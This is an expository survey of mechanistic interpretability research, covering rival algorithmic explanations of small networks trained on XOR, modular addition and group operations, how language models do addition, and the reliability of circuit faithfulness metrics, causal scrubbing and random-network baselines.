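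Another XOR network helps explain the large numbers. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. Both of its first-layer units become less active as the number of 1s in the input rises, so each has three activation levels, one each for zero, one and two 1s. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to choose where to split the three levels into two groups. The unit detects "neither input is 1" if the split is just below the top level, and "not both inputs are 1" if it is just above the bottom level. In some of the 24 interpretations, the first unit is the "neither" detector and the second is the "not both" detector, and in others it is the reverse.

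A later unit receives the outputs of these two units. No input can make "neither is 1" true and "not both are 1" false, so two gates that differ only for that combination fit the later unit equally well. Much of the ambiguity in this circuit therefore comes from describing graded activations with two-valued gates and from never testing combinations that the inputs don't produce. A researcher could test such a combination by setting the two units to values taken from different inputs.

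The algorithm-first strategy includes interventions, but with four possible inputs there are only 16 pairs of base and source for each variable, and each pair tests a single bit. In the network just described, four of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried had perfect mappings, and all four were closely related. Two of them map to the same units and differ only in whether "both" or "not both" counts as 1. The raw counts therefore overstate how many really different algorithms fit, although the two algorithms in the first network do differ.

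As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Noise in the training inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

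Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any explanation that works, even if several do. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics without difficulty, although the two posit different underlying quantities, because they give the same predictions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one to choose, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different algorithm for having one extra step. But unlike the two formulations of mechanics, many rival explanations of a network predict different results for some experiment, which a researcher can then run.

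### Choosing experiments on which the candidates disagree

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such experiments. In its simplest test, each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A pointer below 5 selects the left digit, and any other pointer selects the right one. The network has to decide whether the selected digit is 5 or more. It reduces each digit to a single bit and then combines the three bits.

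In every image the auditor sees, digits of 5 or more are red and smaller ones are green. Each bit might therefore respond to size, to colour, only to large red digits, or to any digit that is large or red. With four options for each of three digits, there are 4³ = 64 candidate explanations. All 64 fit a log of 5,000 images and would fit any longer log of the same kind.

This limits what an auditor can learn by observation alone. If two candidates disagree on 72 per cent of possible interventions, any explanation the auditor reports must disagree with at least one of them on at least 36 per cent. Khanzadeh and colleagues calculated this limit for edits that make at most two changes to the size or colour of digits. They found that any explanation the auditor reports will mispredict at least 36 per cent of the edits, averaged over images, for some network that fits the log.

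An auditor who can edit images does much better. The method picks the smallest edit on which the remaining candidates disagree, runs it, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong answer. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on every permitted edit. Six yes-or-no answers are enough to reduce 64 candidates to one if each answer halves the number left, and with image edits of up to two changes the method never needed more than six. It made 8.6 changes on average, compared with 25.9 for edits chosen at random. Whenever the true explanation was among the 64, the remaining candidates correctly predicted the result of every permitted edit.

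For ten other networks, the correct explanation was not among the 64 candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained the pointer's bit in these networks to encode the pointer's size, but the output didn't depend on this bit and instead used the pointer through a separate pathway. All 64 candidates imply that flipping the bit can change which digit the network selects, so the method never deliberately tested this prediction. When the auditor could also edit the internal bits, every run with up to two changes ended with the remaining candidates giving the same wrong predictions. Twenty more interventions chosen at random exposed 93 per cent of these errors.

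The method therefore narrows a list of candidate algorithms efficiently, but it can't establish whether the list includes the one the network runs. Nobody has a complete list for a language model, and research on much smaller networks shows how easily a candidate can be missed.

### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm that a one-layer transformer uses for modular addition. Let p be the modulus, and let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the *frequency*.

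1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, so that its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Combine the coordinates of a and b to get those of a + b. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

People do the same when they add hours on a clock. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, the hour hand starts at 300 degrees, moves 90 degrees and ends at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. With a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. For p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies, since a wrong answer that scores well on one circle will score badly on others.

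Ablations support this account. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a study of how such networks learn, describes these experiments as strong evidence that the wave-like components matter for getting unseen sums right. Barez and colleagues explain that measures based on the algorithm also showed something accuracy did not, which is that the circuit formed gradually during the long period in which the network still failed on most unseen sums. But the same waves would matter in any algorithm that places numbers on circles, and researchers found another algorithm that does this.

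Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm described above the *Clock* and proposed an alternative, the *Pizza*. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with its attention fixed at a constant value. The second network also learned the task, although it could not multiply in this way.

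Their explanation is that it takes the average of the two points on the circle. The coordinates of this midpoint are

cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2) and cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2).

The midpoint therefore lies inside the circle on a line through the centre, and the direction of the line depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum lie on the same line, like toppings on one cut across a pizza. The network can find out which line it is by using absolute values, which ordinary ReLU units compute easily. The two algorithms give an answer c the scores

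Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

Apart from exact ties, both are highest for the right answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. But the Pizza's score also depends on the distance between a and b. On an ordinary clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 + 2 = 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
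| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and contains no information about the sum. A Pizza network needs other circles to handle such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent. The standard transformer reached 100 per cent with three circles.

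Zhong and colleagues gave three further pieces of evidence. The Pizza uses only the average of the two inputs, so the same small change to either one should have the same effect on the output. The cosine similarity between these effects was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the standard one. They also measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. This ratio was 0.17 in the network with constant attention and 0.85 in the standard one, again as the two algorithms predict. Finally, they isolated each circle in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent, which might have satisfied a researcher who had thought only of the Clock.

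### One algorithm after all?

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design can cause training to produce different algorithms. Later researchers have disputed this in two ways.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each unit has a frequency and responds to a group of possible answers that lie near one another on the circle for that frequency. When units of several frequencies are active, only one answer belongs to all their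 groups.

McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use exact remainders, but found that networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, alongside others that don't, and that both kinds of unit behaved in much the same way. So they widened the definition from exact remainder groups to approximate ones. Because the wider definition excludes fewer networks, a good fit is weaker evidence for it. But the account also leads to a testable prediction, that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained matched it. In networks without attention, they could also replace every unit's input with a fitted combination of sine waves and keep 100 per cent accuracy.

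Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They start from the finding that first-layer units respond approximately as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed offsets. Under some symmetry assumptions, they prove that the activations of all the units of one frequency can form only two shapes. They form the disc of midpoints from the Pizza if φ and φ′ are equal, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if the offsets are independent. The Clock would require a circle, which these assumptions rule out. When they analysed the standard transformer that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock, the activations formed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance within a frequency.

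This is good evidence that the first layer doesn't compute the angle of a + b, as it would under the Clock algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the networks perform the same computation throughout, because networks with similar geometry can compute differently. The difference between 0.17 and 0.85 that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs is also still unexplained.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how individual units combine into a reliable answer. They studied two-layer networks without attention, mostly for p = 23. Each unit has a single frequency, and its output weights are shifted by twice the offset of its input weights. The algebra is simplest for units that square their input. Such a unit adds cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), squares the total, and passes it to answer c with the weight cos(wc + 2φ). The result contains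 one useful term and two others that depend on φ. If the offsets are spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted terms cancel when the next layer adds up all the units. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. What remains is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. If all frequencies are equally strong, the sum of these scores is highest for a + b, while 2a and 2b rise half as far above the other answers. For 3 + 5, the network should therefore score 8 highest, with 6 and 10 tied for second. Unlike a description of the task, a description of the steps can predict which mistakes a network is closest to making.

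The accounts of modular addition now agree that networks place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies. They still differ over which intermediate quantities the networks compute, and over whether two implementations of one abstract plan count as one algorithm or two. More experiments can settle the first question. The second depends on how much detail a claim about an algorithm should include, so researchers have to state the level of detail before they can say whether two networks run the same algorithm.

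### Three accounts of combining shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and can always be undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on several groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them, in which the network represents each input element as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the Clock.

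Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same kind of network for shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. In their account, most units check simple facts about where a card ends up. Suppose the question is whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place m, and the second moves the card in some place k to place 1. The answer is yes exactly when m = k. One unit receives a number for each shuffle:

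| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers add up to 0 if m = k and to a positive or negative total otherwise. A ReLU unit also outputs 0 for negative totals, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. If both units output 0, the card has gone to place 1. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together they identify the combined shuffle. Other units track whether each shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps.

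Stander and colleagues noticed this only when they looked closely at the units' inputs before the ReLU. Each unit's input was almost the same for all shuffles in a set such as "the card in place 5 goes to place 2". They also tested the proposed circuit with causal experiments, but they stress that it was hard to be confident of any conclusion, even though mathematicians understand the setting completely.

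The same units can look like evidence for either account. The five numbers in each row of the table add up to zero, and any function that depends only on where one card goes and averages to zero can be written using the entries of one particular set of matrices for the group. A researcher who tests whether a unit's values come from those matrices will therefore get a perfect match, whether or not the network multiplies any matrices.

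Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, connected the two accounts by finding small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For shuffles of four cards, one such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed therefore play the role of the shuffles in Stander and colleagues' account.

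In the circuits that Wu and colleagues describe, each main unit corresponds to a pair of these vectors. The unit adds a number that depends on the first element to one that depends on the second, then applies a ReLU, so the network never multiplies the two matrices. If x and y are the inputs and z is a possible answer, the circuit's total score for z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the element that undoes x. When z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the element that changes nothing. Wu and colleagues prove that for some kinds of matrix, the right answer always gets the highest score.

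Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that each unit's weights come from one kind of matrix, but this did not show that the network multiplies the matrices. Researchers made progress by looking more closely at the values of individual units and by requiring an explanation to account for the network's accuracy. Wu and colleagues could use their explanation to guarantee that 45 per cent of their networks for shuffles of five cards were at least 95 per cent accurate, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. More than half of the networks still lack such a strong guarantee, so there may be structure that nobody has described yet.

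Researchers also disagree about whether the original proposal has been refuted. McCracken and colleagues say that Stander and colleagues refuted it as a universal algorithm, whereas Wu and colleagues present their own work as a step towards unifying the two accounts. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate remainder groups will explain networks trained on every group, but they tested this only on modular addition. A newer study, *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), examines training and derives the order in which networks learn the wave-like features of a group, starting with the most important.

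### How language models add

Language models learn addition from text, along with everything else, and researchers have proposed three explanations of how they do it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, located the components that matter for arithmetic in several models and examined their individual neurons. Many of the neurons followed simple rules: one might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when a number has a certain last digit or remainder. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule. No single rule determines the answer, but the correct answer fits more of the rules than other answers do. When the researchers disabled the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem, accuracy on that problem fell much more than when they disabled the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the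 models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent a number a mainly through the values

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

As a increases, each pair of waves traces a circle while the first value rises steadily, so the numbers form a *helix*, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with points on the fitted helix and found that the models still got most sums right. They propose that the models use a version of the Clock, combining the helices for a and b into one for a + b.

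In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other computes the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

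The studies looked at different models, which could explain some of the differences between their explanations, but not all of them, because Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The explanations largely describe the same thing at different levels. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) and is active only above 0.9. The cosine is 1 if the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active exactly when the sum ends in 5. Someone who lists those sums will describe a last-digit heuristic, while someone who fits waves to the neuron's input will describe part of a rotation. The two paths in Claude also correspond to parts of the helix, because the steadily rising value and the wave with period 100 indicate a number's approximate size, and the wave with period 10 indicates its last digit.

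None of the three explanations needs a variable for carrying the 1. This agrees with Sutter and colleagues' doubts about the carry that other researchers had apparently found in Llama.

The explanations differ on how a model gets from the two numbers to their sum. A rotation applies one rule to all numbers, while the last-digit path in Claude seems to work more like a table with an entry for each pair of digits. If Claude uses a table, removing the entry for 6 and 9 should spoil both 36 + 59 and 16 + 49 but leave 37 + 58 intact. Damage to a general rotation should affect all three sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know exactly how the models produce the helix for the sum, so a table could even carry out the rotation in the models they studied.

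## What do faithfulness scores measure?

When several explanations of the same network compete, as they do for addition, a score for how well each one fits would help. Such a score is usually meant to measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the network produces its output. Researchers measure faithfulness in several incompatible ways, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

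### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model's reasons may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

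A useful explanation can be unfaithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would help people decide when to trust the model, even though they have nothing to do with how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against measuring faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. They also advise against using the correct answers as the standard, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

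They found that existing tests of faithfulness relied on three assumptions, usually without stating them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The three same-or-different programs violate the first assumption, since they give the same answers by different steps. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail on some inputs, because it simplifies the model. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem.

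The measures can disagree even about a single output. Suppose a model reads a loan application that mentions a steady income, large savings and a clean credit record, and gives these probabilities of approval:

| What the model sees | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Income only | 0.6 |
| Clean record only | 0.5 |
| Savings and clean record | 0.9 |
| Income and savings | 0.6 |

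In one explanation, the model approved the loan because of the income, and in another, because of the clean record. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the probability of approval when the model receives only the part of the input named in the explanation, so a smaller drop is better. The drop is 0.3 for income and 0.4 for the record, so income scores better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the model receives everything except that part, so a larger drop is better. This drop is 0 for income, because the savings make up for it, and 0.3 for the record, so the record scores better.

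Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also disagree in this way with a third measure, *infidelity*. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every part of the input a weight. It is the average squared difference between the actual change in output when the input is altered and the change predicted from the weights.

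According to Shanklin and colleagues, faithfulness measures differ in which altered inputs they use, which responses count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The idea of faithfulness doesn't settle these choices, so evaluators must justify them by the explanation's purpose. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. In a case study of one bank's proposed method for selecting these reasons, the lending setting justified some of the method's choices and left others unresolved.

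### The share of a behaviour that a circuit recovers

The measures in the loan example change only the input. To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how much of the network's behaviour remains. For their benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is a measure of the output, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If m is 4.0 for the full network, 1.0 for the fully ablated one and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8.

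The result depends on the values that replace the ablated activations. Suppose the figures above come from replacing activations with averages. If the researcher instead uses activations from prompts with a different correct answer, these push the fully ablated network towards the wrong answer, and its score falls to −2.0.

| Replacement | Full network | Everything ablated | Circuit | Faithfulness |
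|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Other prompts, circuit's score unchanged | 4.0 | −2.0 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Other prompts, circuit's score falls | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

In the second row, faithfulness rises even though the circuit performs exactly as well as before. The third row is also realistic, because the circuit's components receive inputs from the ablated ones and may respond differently to the new values.

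Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's lead, it might score 4.6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.2. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, each covering circuits of many sizes. The *circuit performance ratio*, where higher is better, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The *circuit–model distance*, where 0 is best, is the area between that curve and 1. If a search method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size, the ratio would be 1.2 and the distance 0.2. Mueller and colleagues recommend the distance when the aim is to explain the full algorithm, since some of the algorithm's steps may lower the right answer's lead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, makes the same recommendation.

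### One circuit with many scores

Much of the research on these scores concerns a circuit of 26 attention heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 Small. The circuit completes a sentence with the name that appears only once, and they reported that it recovered 87 per cent of that name's lead over the repeated one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured it with other reasonable methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and got scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score. Replacing activations with those from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every position in the text.

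The scores even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full network's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent. Computing the percentages first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such values can arise when the full network's lead is close to zero.

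Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps to define the task. They studied a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. The positions are the same in every input, so replacing this connection's activations with those from another input changes nothing, and the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit. Replacing them with zeros removes the position information, so under that method the connection does count. An earlier evaluation had penalized three automated search methods for missing such connections. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods found it perfectly.

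Later studies found the same sensitivity. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that the 26-head circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 with averages, 0.644 with activations from other prompts, and 0.906 with constants trained to make the circuit's output match the network's. They also tested whether the circuit makes the network's mistakes, as Jacovi and Goldberg's advice would require. With averages, the circuit chose the same name as the network on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the network gets right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those the network gets wrong.

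An average over all prompts barely reflects this failure because the mistakes are rare. In one test set, the network made 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit, the share of these mistakes it reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Networks often make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal scores, so small differences between circuit and network can change the answer. Such near-ties don't fully explain the result for the names task, where a gap remained even when Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers for which the scores were equally close.

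Faithfulness scores might still be useful for choosing between circuits if they ranked the circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same search method. It measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the network's, then tested how often the circuit gave the network's answer on new prompts (or, for one task, the correct answer). On four tasks in language models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method.

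Most of these errors were small, with an average loss of between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. The second measure also used ablation, so it doesn't measure the intact network directly. Changing the type of ablation had a more worrying effect. Geng and colleagues made variants of a known circuit for completing a range of years, and ranked them by faithfulness. When they replaced activations with those from other prompts, 4.4 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order. When they used zeros instead, 53.4 per cent were, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse by an average of about 25 percentage points.

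They attribute the errors partly to the altered inputs that the circuit's components receive. For 100 pairs of circuits in the wrong order, they left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the intact network's signals outside them. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the order and also worked on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so the experiment shows that ablating the rest of the network can cause a wrong order, but not that restoring an arbitrary set of signals would fix it.

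A high score may also be of little use for judging the particular circuit. In *GKnow* (2026), a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for pronouns. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20 per cent of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they matched the model. Researchers can check for this problem by replacing the circuit with a random one of the same size, as *MechRL* (2026) does. If the random circuit scores as well, the score depends only on how many connections remain.

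### Testing what the components compute

A circuit is a list of components and connections, so its score doesn't test any claim about what the components compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a method that does. It starts from the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. The test has four steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of variables, and say which part of the network holds each one.
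2. Work out which inputs the hypothesis treats as interchangeable for each part. If a part records only whether a number is above 3, then 5 and 8 are interchangeable there. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, all inputs are interchangeable.
3. Run the network, but give each part the activation from a randomly chosen interchangeable input.
4. Compare the resulting *loss*, or average error, with the network's normal loss and with the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

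The share of the loss recovered is

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss).

For example, if the normal loss is 0, the shuffled loss is 68 and the scrubbed loss is 17, the hypothesis recovers 51/68, or 75 per cent.

One hypothesis about the network that adds a, b and c is that it computes a + b first. This sum is 4 on both [1, 3, 5] and [4, 0, 7]. If the hypothesis is right, the output on the first input should therefore stay at 9 when the activation that supposedly holds a + b is replaced with its value from the second. If the activation actually holds b + c, the replacement changes its value from 8 to 7 and the output becomes 8. Causal scrubbing tests whether the network behaves the same after swaps that shouldn't matter, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether a swap changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

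*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on small programs with known steps. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the experimenters tested 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct hypothesis and its equivalents had a loss of about 0, and the loss rose as hypotheses got more of the additions wrong. Shuffling the answers gave a loss of 68.2. The method can therefore distinguish some algorithms that always produce the same output.

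It can also accept a false hypothesis when errors cancel. Another program receives a list that ends in either 1 or −1, adds up the whole list, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis says that the last number doesn't matter, which allows the researcher to replace it at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Normal error | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
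| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 in both columns, so the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss, even though the program does use the last number. Comparing the errors one by one would show that the hypothesis is wrong. Changes in the errors are more likely to cancel out when a network performs badly, because a replacement can then improve some answers while making others worse.

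A hypothesis can also pass because it is too general. For example, the hypothesis that one part of a network sorts a list passes whether that part uses Quicksort or Mergesort, which sort in different steps. The hypothesis that a network subtracts also passes here when the network uses the lookup table from the same-or-different task, because exchanging rows with the same difference never changes the answer. One commenter on the post recommends viewing causal scrubbing as a way to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a true prediction can also follow from a false hypothesis.

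### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some places passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, including the random language models that reached an IIA of 100 per cent. As a first remedy, the paper proposes a *random-network baseline*. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computes

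p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random copies rarely do as well. The lowest possible p is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 copies and about 0.01 with 100.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

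A third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The model's initial vectors for the place names already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network.

These probes find real information, because even a random network carries traces of the words in its input, and a word like "superb" is evidence of a positive review. But this doesn't show that the network has worked out the sentiment. Comparing the trained network with random copies, rather than with guessing, separates what training has added from what the input already provides.

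### Explanations as statistical estimates

Doing better than a random network is a weak test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer (such as what the network would output if one activation had a different value), what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to score a wrong answer. The best explanation is the allowed one with the lowest average error over these questions. Circuit faithfulness and IIA are both special cases. For circuit faithfulness, the questions are only about what happens when one ablates everything outside the circuit.

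In this framework, an explanation can fail in four ways. The estimate may be inaccurate because there is too little data, even the best allowed explanation may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the score may measure something other than what the researcher claims. More data helps only with the first. If several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but they would have to state that choice.

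*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) deals with the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Its method applies to any score between 0 and 1 that averages over a stated set of inputs and interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of interventions in advance, 738 are enough, by a standard formula, to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee no longer holds if researchers watch the result as it comes in and stop when it looks good, as they often do.

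Asiaee's solution is to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all possible stopping points. After n interventions, the permitted chance is

6 × 0.05 / (π²n²),

which is about 3 per cent for the first, 0.8 per cent for the second and 0.3 per cent for the third. The infinite series adds up to 5 per cent, so the researcher can stop at any time. A more efficient version takes the variation in the results into account and needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions in Asiaee's experiments.

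The method gives precise results for the names task. Asiaee copied heads from a normal run into a run with a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the right name's lead returned. Five circuits of 3 to 13 heads each recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the lead, with a margin of error of about 0.005 after 2,000 interventions. As with other denoising experiments, the result doesn't show that three heads could do the task almost alone.

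The precision also applies only to the chosen interventions. One simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped. Agreement fell to 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimating a score but leaves open whether the score captures the network's causal structure.

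### What a perfect score leaves open

If a circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1.0, with a negligible margin of error, then the circuit is sufficient to give the right answer the same average lead as in the full network, for the chosen prompts and ablation. The circuit may still differ from the network on every prompt, as long as the differences cancel out. Even an exact match on one prompt is weak evidence that the two compute the same function. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that the circuit could compute a vastly different function that happens to have the same value on that prompt.

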